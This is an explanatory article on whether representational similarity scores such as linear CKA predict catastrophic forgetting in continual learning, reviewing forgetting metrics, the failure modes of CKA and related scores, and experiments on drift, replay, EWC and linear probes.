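# Does representational similarity predict how much a neural network forgets in continual learning?

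## Forgetting, and the three comparisons called representational similarity

Continual learning means training one neural network on a sequence of tasks, with little or no access to the data from earlier tasks. The network consists of layers of simple numerical units, and training adjusts the weights between them until the network's outputs fit the training examples. Training on a new task usually worsens performance on the old ones, which researchers call forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is fast and severe. Some researchers try to predict how much a network will forget by measuring the similarity of its internal activations. Whether this works depends heavily on which activations they compare, and the term "representational similarity" is used for three different comparisons.

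*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) describes experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and by Ratcliff in 1990 in which simple networks drastically forgot a first set of data after even a little training on a second. These results contradicted a 1986 guess by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues that forgetting might be mild, since the many small weight changes made for a new task could mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. A shortage of capacity does not explain the forgetting, because the same network can learn both tasks if training mixes their examples together.

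### A two-task example

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, split it in half. Their network first learned to tell apart airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer (task A). It then learned dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks (task B), typically with 30 passes through the training images for each task and no return to the first five classes. To measure forgetting, one tests the network on task-A images that it never trained on, once before it learns task B and once after:

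$$F = (\text{accuracy on A before learning B}) - (\text{accuracy on A after learning B})$$

If accuracy on task A falls from 80% to 55%, F is 0.25. A negative F means that learning B improved performance on A. In *Neural Succession*, Dipu, Shamil and Chowdhury (2026) split CIFAR-10 into five two-class tasks and trained a network on every ordered pair. F ranged from 0.16 to 0.41 over the 20 pairs. A drop of 0.41 leaves accuracy at 59% at best, and guessing would give 50% on a two-class task.

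With more than two tasks, the definition of forgetting must specify which earlier accuracy to compare against. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, subtract current accuracy from the best accuracy the network previously had on the old task. Suppose accuracy on task 1 is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after the network learns each of four tasks in turn. Forgetting is 0.3 if measured from the peak but 0.2 if measured from the end of training on task 1. Such a choice can change the correlation between similarity and forgetting even when the network is the same.

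### Three settings, one head or several

A great deal depends on whether the network receives a task label with each test image. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three settings. In task-incremental learning the network gets the label, so it only has to choose among the five classes of task A when it sees a task-A image. In class-incremental learning it gets no label and must choose among all ten classes, including pairs such as cat and dog that it never saw together in training. Domain-incremental learning also withholds the label, but the possible answers stay the same from task to task while the kind of input changes. Ramasesh and colleagues built an example from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 narrow classes. The answers are broad categories such as "aquatic mammals" and "fruits and vegetables". The first task uses images of dolphins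 and apples, and the second uses whales and oranges.

The settings use different designs for the network's last layer, called the readout or head, which turns internal activity into an answer. A multi-head network has one head per task and needs the task label to pick the right one. A single-head network uses the same head for all tasks. In a multi-head network, training on task B doesn't change task A's head, so any forgetting of task A must come from changes in the shared layers below. In a single-head network, forgetting can also come from changes to the head.

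An experiment by van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias shows how much harder the label-free settings are. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 in ten steps of ten classes each, with no protection against forgetting. They also trained the network on all the data at once, as an upper bound on performance.

| Setting | Final accuracy, trained in sequence | Final accuracy, trained on everything at once |
|---|---|---|
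| Task-incremental | 61% | 79% |
| Domain-incremental | 18% | 47% |
| Class-incremental | 8% | 50% |

These are averages over all ten tasks at the end of training, not values of F, and the class-incremental gap also reflects the difficulty of separating classes that never appeared together. Still, they are reason enough to check whether a result from one setting holds in another. Much of the evidence on similarity and forgetting comes from multi-head networks in the task-incremental setting, the easiest of the three.

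### What a representation is

When a network processes a photograph, each unit in a given layer takes a numerical value, and the list of those values is the layer's representation of that photograph. For a set of images, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, define the representation as a matrix with one row per image and one column per unit, so 1,000 images and a layer of 512 units give a 1,000 by 512 matrix. It is often easier to picture each image as a point in a 512-dimensional space, where a "direction" is a pattern of activity across the units.

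Two networks may have similar representations and give different outputs, or the reverse, because outputs also depend on the readout. A network may therefore fail task A at its output while its representations still separate cats from deer well. Retraining only the head on task-A data would then recover the lost accuracy. A linear probe tests for this by training a new linear classifier on the frozen representations. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, describe an ongoing dispute over how much representations forget, and argue against the view that they forget very little. Here, "forgetting" alone means the drop in accuracy at the output, F.

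### Three comparisons under one name

Researchers take two sets of representations and ask how alike they are. What differs is where the two sets come from.

| Comparison | The two sets of representations | When one can measure it | What "more similar, less forgetting" would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task overlap | Task-A inputs and task-B inputs, in one network | Before learning B, given inputs from both tasks | New tasks that use the same directions as the old one do less damage |
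| Representation drift | The same inputs, in one network at two points in training | During or after learning B | Networks that change less inside lose less |
| Cross-network similarity | The same inputs, in two separately trained networks | Whenever both networks exist | Networks that resemble some reference network lose less |

Of the three comparisons, task overlap is the natural candidate for predicting forgetting, since it is available before any forgetting happens, but the direction of its effect is in doubt. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) varied how many classes the last task of a sequence shared with the first, and found that forgetting of the first task rose with the number of unshared classes. Ramasesh and colleagues instead blended the images and labels of a second task with those of the first in varying proportions, and found the most forgetting at intermediate similarity. The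 two results need not conflict, because a later task that shares classes with the first may also give the network fresh practice on them, while a half-and-half blend may interfere with what it learned. Both experiments varied the tasks themselves, by shared classes or by mixing, which is not quite the same as measuring how far the tasks use the same directions inside the network.

If drift is zero in the last layer before the head, a multi-head network that learns task B does not forget task A. Task A's head receives the same representations of task-A images as before and gives the same answers, so F is zero. A single-head network can still forget, because the shared head may have changed. When the representations do move, drift is a looser guide to forgetting in both designs. A large movement can leave the answers unchanged if it is in directions that the head ignores, while a small one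 can change them if it crosses the boundary between cat and deer. Evidence is therefore needed to establish how well drift predicts forgetting.

Drift also can't be measured as early as task overlap, because task B causes no change until training on it begins. Drift can still warn of forgetting. *Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) tracked a measure of ongoing representation change, called flux, and found that it tends to precede forgetting when training switches tasks. Flux might help someone decide when to intervene in a training run, but it can't help them choose which task to train on.

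Cross-network similarity differs from the other two comparisons because it need not involve a second task. It is measured between two networks, whereas forgetting is measured in each network separately. To relate similarity to forgetting, a researcher needs either a reference network that the others resemble to varying degrees or a group of networks whose average similarity to one another changes under some treatment. Even then the connection can be weak, because two networks with nearly identical representations after task A might forget very different amounts if one next learns to recognize trucks and the other learns to recognize dogs.

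Linear CKA (centered kernel alignment with a linear kernel), the most common similarity score, compares two sets of representations of the same inputs and gives a value from 0 to 1. It suits drift and cross-network similarity, but not directly task overlap, where the inputs differ.

### Where adversarial robustness comes in

Adversarial robustness is how well a network keeps its answers when an attacker slightly changes the inputs to cause errors. The attacker looks for the change that most increases the network's error within a size limit, usually written ε. Training on such altered inputs produces networks that only larger changes can fool (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025, *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*).

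Research has connected this property to both similarity between networks and forgetting. In *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that networks with different architectures become more alike internally as they become more robust. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich confirmed this on ImageNet1k, a large collection of photographs, but not consistently on other datasets. In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe training on a new task as an unintended adversarial attack on the old one through the network's weights.

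Robust networks are more alike, but this does not imply that they also forget less. An ordinary adversarial attack changes the input and leaves the weights alone, while training on a new task changes the weights, so a network could withstand one and not the other.

### Three meanings of "predict"

The claim that similarity predicts forgetting can be weak or strong, depending on what "predicts" means. In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2010) distinguishes among using statistical models to describe an association in data, to predict new observations, and to test a causal explanation. Success at one does not guarantee success at another. Shmueli shows that a wrong but simpler model can sometimes predict better than the correct one, because estimating its parameters from limited data may introduce less error.

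In the weakest sense used in research on forgetting, similarity "predicts" forgetting if it correlates with F across a set of task pairs after both have been measured. Dipu and colleagues scored how well the network's existing features supported task B in each of their 20 pairs, and found a correlation of −0.789 between that score and forgetting, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation. They computed the score before the network learned task B, but the correlation on its own is still descriptive because it uses the forgetting of all 20 pairs.

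Forecasting is a stricter test than correlation, because the researcher fits the relation on some cases and then predicts forgetting in the others. When Dipu and colleagues held out one pair at a time, their forecasts were off by 7.62 percentage points on average, compared with 10.03 for guessing the average forgetting of the other pairs. Using the score therefore cut the error on unseen pairs by about a quarter, a much smaller improvement than the correlation might suggest.

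Neither result shows why the network forgets. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) makes the same criticism of research on task similarity in general, which it says successfully predicts which task configurations cause forgetting but does not explain the mechanism inside the representations. Explaining forgetting requires knowing how it would change if the similarity were different and everything else stayed the same. Observed correlations often cannot show this because of confounds, third factors that change both measured similarity and forgetting. For example, raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, may well increase both drift and forgetting. The two would then rise together across training runs even if drift did not itself cause forgetting. An intervention can test for causation by deliberately changing the representations, holding the learning rate and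 the tasks fixed, and measuring whether F changes.

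## How similarity is measured, and what the scores miss

Linear CKA compares two matrices, X and Y, whose rows hold the representations of the same inputs in the same order. To measure drift, row 17 of X might be a layer's response to a photograph of a cat before the network learned task B, and row 17 of Y its response to the same photograph afterwards. The matrices may have different numbers of columns, since two layers may have different numbers of units. After centering every column, which means subtracting its mean, one computes

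$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

Here ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) gave this formula in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, which made the score popular.

The numerator is the sum of the squared covariances between each unit in X and each unit in Y. Kornblith and colleagues show that it can also be computed by comparing inputs. The matrix XXᵀ lists the dot product of every pair of inputs in the first representation, YYᵀ does so for the second, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two lists. CKA is high when inputs that resemble each other in X also resemble each other in Y.

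CKA stays the same when the whole cloud of points is rotated or reflected, when the units are reordered, or when all activations are multiplied by one positive constant, but it changes when some directions are stretched more than others. An older family of scores, based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), stays the same under every invertible linear map, including uneven stretching. The rationale was that the next layer's weights could undo such a map. But Kornblith and colleagues proved that once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, a score with this property can't distinguish between any two full-rank representations. They also argue that a score should depend on the scale of different directions because training does.

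Whether a score should ignore rotation depends on the comparison. Klabunde and colleagues say a measure should ignore exactly those transformations under which one would call two representations equivalent. Unit 5 in one network has no counterpart in a separately trained one, so ignoring rotation makes sense there. In one network before and after training on task B, the units do correspond. If that network is multi-head, task A's head still applies the same weights to those units, so a rotation can make its outputs wrong.

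### Four points in a plane

Suppose a layer has two units, and four inputs land at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). A readout correctly classifies all four as "cat" if the first coordinate is positive and "deer" if it is negative. Training on another task then rotates the points by 90 degrees counterclockwise, so (1, 1) moves to (−1, 1) and (1, −1) moves to (1, 1). CKA between the activations before and after the rotation is exactly 1. The old readout now classifies only two of the four inputs correctly, which is chance, but a retrained readout would classify all four correctly.

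Suppose the task depends on the sign of the second coordinate, and later training sets that coordinate to zero for every input. No readout, old or new, can then recover the task. Before the change, XᵀX has two diagonal entries of 4, so its norm is √32. After it, YᵀY and YᵀX each have one nonzero entry, 4, so CKA is 16 / (√32 × 4), or 0.71.

CKA is much less sensitive to this loss if the second coordinate was small to begin with. If the four points start at (±1, ±0.1), the sign of the second coordinate still determines the answer, and the readout still gets every point right. Deleting that coordinate still removes all the information the task needs, but CKA is now 0.99995.

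| Change to the representation | Task depends on | Linear CKA | Accuracy, old readout | Accuracy, retrained readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate by 90° | First coordinate | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Delete second coordinate | Second coordinate | 0.71 | 50% | 50% |
| Delete second coordinate after it shrank tenfold | Second coordinate | 0.99995 | 50% | 50% |
| Stretch the shrunken coordinate back tenfold | Second coordinate | 0.71 | 100% | 100% |

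A score can therefore stay high even when forgetting is total. In the last row, the score is only 0.71 but nothing is forgotten, because stretching a coordinate does not change any of its signs.

The reason is that CKA weights directions by the square of their variance. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances along a representation's principal components, the perpendicular directions that capture the most variation, in descending order. If one keeps the top k components and deletes the rest, the score between the original and what remains is

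$$\text{CKA}=\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_1^2+\dots+\lambda_k^2}{\lambda_1^2+\lambda_2^2+\dots}}$$

A coordinate one tenth the size of another has one hundredth of the variance, so it contributes one ten-thousandth as much to the sum in the denominator. The formula does not depend on what the readout uses.

### Procrustes, distance matrices and neighbours

The orthogonal Procrustes distance is the difference that remains between two representations after one has been rotated or reflected to match the other as closely as possible. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) uses a squared form that, for matrices centered and scaled to norm 1, runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2. It differs from CKA mainly in how it weights the patterns that the two representations share. The singular values of YᵀX give the strengths of these patterns. CKA adds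 up their squares, while Procrustes adds up the values themselves, as *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out, so weak directions count for more in Procrustes. Deleting the shrunken coordinate in the example gives a squared distance of 0.0099, which is very small for the loss of an entire task but far larger than the 0.00005 by which CKA falls short of 1.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. It computes the distance between every pair of inputs within each of the two representations, then correlates the two lists of distances, usually by rank. The researcher has to choose the distance measure and the type of correlation, whereas CKA's definition fixes both.

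Nearest-neighbour overlap is a more local measure. It takes each input's k nearest neighbours in each representation, computes the share common to both lists, and averages this share over inputs. Only the membership of each list matters, so the score can stay at 1 even when all the distances change. In the example with the shrunken coordinate, each point's nearest neighbour is the point that differs only in the second coordinate. Deleting that coordinate makes the two points coincide, so they remain nearest neighbours and the overlap for k = 1 is 1. Rank-based RSA gives 0.87, and a researcher could not tell from any of these scores that accuracy on the task had fallen to chance.

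### Why CKA does not measure task overlap

All of these scores require each row of one matrix to correspond to the same row of the other. When they are used to measure task overlap, the rows don't correspond, because one matrix holds responses to cats and deer and the other holds responses to trucks and ships. Any pairing of rows is arbitrary, but the score depends on it. Suppose four task-B images land on exactly the same four points as four task-A images. If both matrices list the points in the same order, CKA is 1. Swapping the first two rows of the task-B matrix can lower CKA to 0.5, even though the network and the images are unchanged.

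*Measuring Domain Shifts using Deep Learning Remote Photoplethysmography Model Similarity* (2024) studies networks that estimate a person's pulse from video, and computes CKA between one network's activations on two datasets. It warns that the mismatch between the inputs may make the score a weaker measure of the difference between the datasets.

Even with sensible pairing, CKA would not measure task overlap, because it ignores rotation and overlap depends on which directions the tasks use. Suppose a layer has four units, and task A's inputs vary only in the first two, at (±1, ±1, 0, 0), while task B's vary only in the last two, at (0, 0, ±1, ±1). If the rows are in matching order, CKA is 1 even though the tasks have no direction in common.

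Researchers have three alternatives. Subspace overlap compares the main directions of variation. If the columns of U_A are the k leading principal directions of the task-A representations, each of length 1, and U_B holds the same for task B, then

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{1}{k}\,\lVert U_A^\top U_B\rVert_F^2$$

Subspace overlap is 1 when the two tasks' activations vary within the same k-dimensional subspace and 0 when their subspaces are perpendicular. It doesn't require paired inputs, because it compares patterns across units, and both tasks use the same units. But it gives the strongest and weakest of the k directions equal weight, and the researcher has to choose k.

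Kernel overlap is the dot product between the representations of a task-A image and a task-B image, computed for every such pair. Ramasesh and colleagues use it in their mathematical model of forgetting. It depends on how strongly each image activates the shared directions. Unless the representations are centered, it also includes activity common to all images.

The third option is to train a copy of the network on each task, give both copies the same additional images (a shared probe set), and compute CKA between their representations. The rows now correspond, but the score measures similarity between networks. This method also requires training on task B first, which makes task overlap much less useful as an early warning.

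### One moved point, and hundreds of deleted components

Even where the rows do correspond, CKA can respond strongly to harmless changes. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved what happens when one copies a representation and moves some of its points a long way in one direction. If only one point moves, and it started at a typical distance from the center, the limit of CKA is

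$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{n-1}$$

where n is the number of inputs and d is the participation ratio, an estimate of how many dimensions the data effectively fill. In the four-point example d is 2, so sending (1, 1) outward along its own diagonal brings CKA down to 0.47 without changing the sign of any coordinate. With 10,000 images and 25 effective dimensions the limit is 0.0005.

Davari and colleagues tested the result on a nine-layer image network trained on CIFAR-10. They took its last-layer representations of 10,000 training images and fitted a linear classifier that separated the ten classes with about 91% accuracy. They then shifted a subset of the representations in a direction that crossed none of the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and shifted versions fell to nearly 0, but the classifier still labelled both with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single image's representation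 also lowered CKA, though it had to move much further.

They also retrained the network itself to lower the CKA between all its layers while imitating its own earlier outputs, and accuracy went from 85.9% to 85.4%. When they raised the CKA instead, accuracy was 85.5%. A plot of the last hidden layer after this second change showed that a subset of one class had moved away from everything else, much as the theorem would suggest. These experiments show that a low CKA score does not prove forgetting, but they do not establish how often such shifts happen in continual learning, because ordinary training on a second task does not aim to change CKA.

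Ding and colleagues found the opposite error, a high similarity score despite lost information, in BERT, a language model from Google. They deleted principal components from its last layer one after another, starting with the smallest, and along the way trained linear probes to classify movie-review sentences as positive or negative. Their threshold for a noticeable change was the distance between copies of BERT that differ only in their random starting weights. They then recorded how much they could delete before the distance from the original layer, according to each measure, exceeded that threshold.

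| Score | Share of components deleted at that point | Probe accuracy, from 80% at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so the probe had lost more than half of its above-chance accuracy before CKA passed the threshold. The CCA-based score seems the best of the three on this test, but it fails another. It placed layer 7 of one BERT further from layer 7 of a differently initialized BERT than from any other layer of its own network. A score this sensitive to the random starting weights is of little use for comparing separate networks.

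### Scores for unrelated data

Two representations with nothing in common ought to score 0, and with linear CKA they often don't. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other, independent random matrices of 1,024 rows. As they widened these from 10 to 250,000 columns, CKA rose steadily. For two unrelated random representations with P units each and N inputs, an approximation they cite reduces to

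$$\text{CKA}\approx\frac{P}{P+N+1}$$

With 512 units, this gives 0.34 for 1,000 images and 0.05 for 10,000. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, which lowers these figures.

A corrected version, called debiased CKA, stayed at zero in the same test. Murphy and colleagues also compared image networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures, then shuffled the order of the pictures in the brain data so that the two sets no longer matched. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for the matched brain scans than for the shuffled ones, and it was no different for magnetic recordings of brain activity. Debiased CKA was zero for all the shuffled data and slightly positive for the matched scans.

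Using more inputs also helps make the scores stable. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA was stable across repeated samples of 10,000 images. A version of CKA that puts more weight on small distances varied somewhat more, even with samples of 30,000.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a correction that works for any score. One shuffles the rows of Y, recomputes the score, and repeats this, 200 times in their experiments. The shuffled scores show what chance produces with these particular activations. If τ is the value that only 5% of them would exceed, the calibrated score is

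$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

for a score with a maximum of 1. Perfect similarity stays at 1 and anything at or below τ becomes 0. They also deal with selection. Researchers often compute similarity for every pair of layers and report the highest value, which tends to rise with the number of layers even in pure noise. The remedy is to take the same maximum in every shuffle. A researcher who tries every layer and reports the one whose CKA best tracks forgetting makes a similar selection, and needs a similar correction.

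Calibrating similarity scores can change the conclusions drawn from them. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that as models become more capable, they come to represent the world alike, even across vision and language. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, Gröger and colleagues found that calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for nearest-neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. With k neighbours chosen from n inputs, the overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1), regardless of layer width. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models come to agree on which inputs are neighbours, but found little evidence that their overall geometry converges.

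Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They show that calibrating a maximum over layers can itself remove a trend, because the chance level of the maximum grows with the effective dimension of the representations. For one family of language models, LLaMA-1, calibration turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85. With a fixed layer and the original study's preprocessing, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. They therefore consider global convergence an open question. Nearest-neighbour overlap also depends on the number of inputs. With k fixed, neighbours are closer in a larger set, so studies with different numbers of inputs compare structure at different scales.

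Chance levels matter less when a study compares one layer of one network before and after task B, because the width and the number of inputs stay the same. They matter more when it compares forgetting across networks of different sizes, where width could affect both the score and F.

### Symmetries and the choice of inputs

*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes a problem that debiasing and calibration don't help with. Suppose inputs differ only in their angle, from 0 to 360 degrees, and each of four units responds to a half-circle of angles, with the units' preferred angles 90 degrees apart. If all four preferred angles shift by the same amount, a suitable linear readout can still recover the input perfectly, but the dot product between the representations of two inputs 90 degrees apart ranges from 0 to 0.5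 depending on the shift. The shift does not simply rotate the representations, so CKA can change while the information stays the same.

They then trained 1,000 networks to compress and reconstruct 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. Each network settled on its own starting angle. The further apart two networks' angles were, the lower their CKA (a correlation of −0.91), but the angle had no clear relation to how well a network reconstructed the images (a correlation of 0.03). When simpler networks kept training on the same data, the arrangement continued to turn, and the pattern of similarities between inputs drifted with it. The effect shrinks when many units cover the angles densely, although training sometimes aligned 15 units into only four directions.

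The implications for forgetting depend on the readout. In these networks, the output layer kept adapting to changes in the layers below it. An old task's head does not adapt while the network learns another task, so the same drift could reduce accuracy on the old task. When one compares separate networks or retrains the readout, a fall in CKA of this kind does not indicate whether information was lost.

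The choice of inputs can matter more than any of this. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) scored 27 representations, most of them from speech and audio models, by how well they matched the acoustic arrangement of vowels in 15 languages. That arrangement can be measured from the sound itself, so the right answer is known independently. In English, pretrained models beat simple spectral features by 0.0545. But if two analysts each picked five vowel categories at random, they would report gaps that differed by 0.146 on average. Increasing the number of categories from 5 to 28 changed the gap by only 0.005.

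The choice of score mattered less. RSA, CKA and Procrustes ranked the 27 representations almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, or 0.78 to 0.91 without the untrained controls. But when only five vowel categories were used, two random selections of categories gave rankings of the trained and spectral representations that correlated at 0.31. The sizes of these effects are specific to vowels, but the choice of categories matters in forgetting studies too. Researchers have to choose which task-A images to track, and a set with few of the easily confused cats and deer may show little drift even though the network forgets those classes most.

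### The case for calibrated and combined scores

Davari and colleagues note that many applications may never encounter the transformations they studied, and they recommend using several measures, each tied to a stated notion of similarity, rather than abandoning CKA. *Contravariance Theory* proves that if linear CKA is close to 1, a single rotation and rescaling brings the two sets of activations close together on average. However, a readout may depend on a direction that contributes almost nothing to that average. The guarantee is therefore consistent with the shrunken-coordinate example, in which the points barely moved but the ability to do the task was lost.

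Procrustes was the most consistent score in tests by Ding and colleagues, who correlated each score with differences in the representations' performance. When they deleted components of the representations, the rank correlation with lost probe accuracy was 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.75 for CKA. When they compared layers at different depths in BERT, CKA did slightly better (0.88 to 0.86 on one task, 0.91 to 0.89 on another). Among 100 image networks that differed only in their random seed, the correlation with differences in accuracy on corrupted images was just 0.06 for Procrustes and 0.04 for CKA. If networks trained in the same way also differ only slightly in how much they forget, either score is unlikely to predict those differences well.

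Other proposals change what the score covers. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (2025) proposes a variant of CKA, meant to be more reliable, that is based on the curved, lower-dimensional surface on which the data may lie. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) scores each input separately, whereas CKA gives one number for all of them. Separate scores could be useful for studying forgetting, which may be concentrated in a few classes while the average hardly changes.

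Corrections such as debiasing and calibration deal with the chance level, but they don't make a similarity score depend on what the readout uses, so the most useful addition to CKA is a direct test of the task. Accuracy with the old head shows whether the network still answers correctly, and a linear probe shows whether the information survives. The four-point example shows why it helps to use all of these measures together. If CKA is near 1 and the old head fails but the probe succeeds, the representation has probably rotated, and retraining the head will restore the task. If the probe fails too, the network has probably lost a low-variance direction that the task depended on, and the shared layers will have to relearn it.

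## Whether a network that changes less inside forgets less

Ramasesh and colleagues used linear CKA to find where in a network forgetting happens. They ran the two-task CIFAR-10 experiment on three common types of image network: VGG, ResNet and DenseNet. Each processes an image in a series of stages, with several layers per stage. For every stage, they computed CKA between its activations just before and after the network learned task B. In all three networks, the stages near the input barely changed, while those near the output changed a lot. In the ResNet, CKA was close to 1 in the first stage and about 0.2 in the last.

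The same pattern appeared in single-head networks on the CIFAR-100 tasks, where the categories stay the same but the examples within them change, such as from dolphins to whales. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compared four language models before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) and also found the largest changes in the later layers.

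A high CKA score in an early layer is weak evidence that the layer stayed the same. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) computed CKA between a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and a retrained reference network, and got about 0.9 in the first three of four layers. Networks trained on similar photographs may have similar early layers anyway, so 0.9 may be close to the lowest score to expect there.

Some of the change in later layers comes from how task B begins. A multi-head network starts task B with a new head with random weights, and the layers below immediately begin adapting to it. Ramasesh and colleagues tried training only the new head for up to five passes through the data before training the rest of the network. All three architectures then forgot less of task A and learned task B about as well. So the amount of forgetting depends on more than the pair of tasks, and the amount of drift probably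 does too.

### Replay, elastic weight consolidation and harmless drift

Replay and elastic weight consolidation are two common defences against forgetting. Replay keeps a store of task-A examples and mixes some of them into the training on task B. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) doesn't need the old examples once task B begins. It adds a penalty to the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

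$$L = L_B + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i s_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

Here L_B is the loss on task B, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value at the end of task A, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The importance sᵢ is large if a small change to weight i would greatly change the network's predictions on task A. EWC estimates sᵢ from squared gradients on task-A data, and Ramasesh and colleagues found that 200 images were enough.

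As the share of replayed data or the size of λ increased, the ResNet kept more of its accuracy on task A, and CKA between its activations before and after task B rose, especially in the later stages. VGG and DenseNet behaved the same way.

If drift caused forgetting, we would expect methods that reduce forgetting to reduce drift too, but they could also reduce drift as a side effect. EWC holds weights in place, which limits drift whether or not the drift is harmful. Replay trains the network to keep giving the right answers on task A, which might preserve accuracy even if the representations moved.

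Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, found that replay allows a network's internal representations to change. They trained ResNets on 20 tasks of five ImageNet classes each, and after every task recorded the activations for the same held-out images from task 1. With replay, accuracy on task 1 stayed high throughout, while the activation vector for each image became less and less like the original as the network learned more tasks.

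The relations between images changed much less. In the last three of the network's four stages, CKA was 0.87 to 0.97 between one task and the next, and still about 0.68 to 0.80 after 19 further tasks. Much of the drift therefore resembled a rotation. The first stage was less stable than early layers usually are. Its CKA was only about 0.64 even between consecutive tasks, and it varied a lot between networks.

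They got a similar result with recurrent networks, which process inputs over time, on 18 simple cognitive tasks. With replay, accuracy on almost every earlier task stayed at 95% or more, but the correlation between a network's activity early and late in the sequence of tasks, measured on the same trial, fell to 0.59.

Replay probably makes drift harmless because it also retrains the readout on old examples. Unlike a frozen readout, the retrained one can adjust as the representations change.

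Si and Qin also controlled drift directly by keeping replay and adding a penalty on any movement of the task-1 activations in the last two stages. A stronger penalty reduced drift but left accuracy on task 1 about the same, so networks that changed less inside did not forget less. It also lowered accuracy on new tasks. However, replay had already preserved most of the task-1 accuracy, which left little forgetting to prevent, so the result doesn't show that drift would be harmless without replay.

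At the strength Si and Qin chose, EWC almost froze the representations, and the networks learned later tasks poorly. A network that hardly learns task B is unlikely to forget much of task A, so comparisons between methods can show low drift and low forgetting together simply because one method learned less. Si and Qin did not match the methods on how well the networks learned new tasks, and they treat EWC as a reference point rather than a fair competitor. They also used a single task order and gave the networks the task label at test time.

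### Whether the representation forgets at all

Data from Ramasesh and colleagues give a reason to doubt that low CKA in the later layers means those layers lost information about task A. After task B, they trained a linear classifier to recognize the task-A classes from the activations of the whole network. In the ResNet, training on task B had lowered task-A accuracy from 77.1% to 59.2%, and the new classifier reached 75.9%. VGG had fallen from 79.7% to 58.8% and recovered to 79.0%. DenseNet had lost the most, from 86.9% to 47.5%, and recovered to 80.2%. The classifier relied less on the final layers than one trained before task B, so some of the recovery may have come from earlier layers that had hardly changed.

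Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, therefore probed each block separately. Davari is also the first author of the work on moved points and CKA in the previous section. For each block, they trained one linear probe on its activations before task B and another on its activations afterwards, using task-A training data for both. They call the drop in accuracy from the first probe to the second "representation forgetting". They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with the same kinds of network and compared their results with the CKA scores from Ramasesh and colleagues.

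| Block | CKA | Probe accuracy before task B | Probe accuracy after task B | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, first | 0.97 | 63.5% | 64.6% | +1.1 |
| ResNet, fourth | 0.78 | 77.6% | 76.5% | −1.1 |
| ResNet, fifth | 0.31 | 80.1% | 79.0% | −1.1 |
| ResNet, last | 0.22 | 85.8% | 80.1% | −5.7 |
| VGG, last | 0.66 | 81.5% | 75.5% | −6.1 |

The ResNet's output accuracy fell from about 85% to 64%, but the accuracy of the probe on its last block fell by only 5.7 points. Most of the forgetting therefore came from a mismatch between the old head and the new representation.

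The table also shows that CKA poorly tracks the loss of usable information. The fourth and fifth ResNet blocks lost the same amount, although their CKA scores were 0.78 and 0.31. The last VGG block lost more than five times as much as the fifth ResNet block, although its CKA was more than twice as high. The first ResNet block changed slightly and became more useful for task A, but CKA doesn't measure whether a change is a gain or a loss. These differences are not small, which matters because the scores and the probes come from different training runs and small differences between them would mean little.

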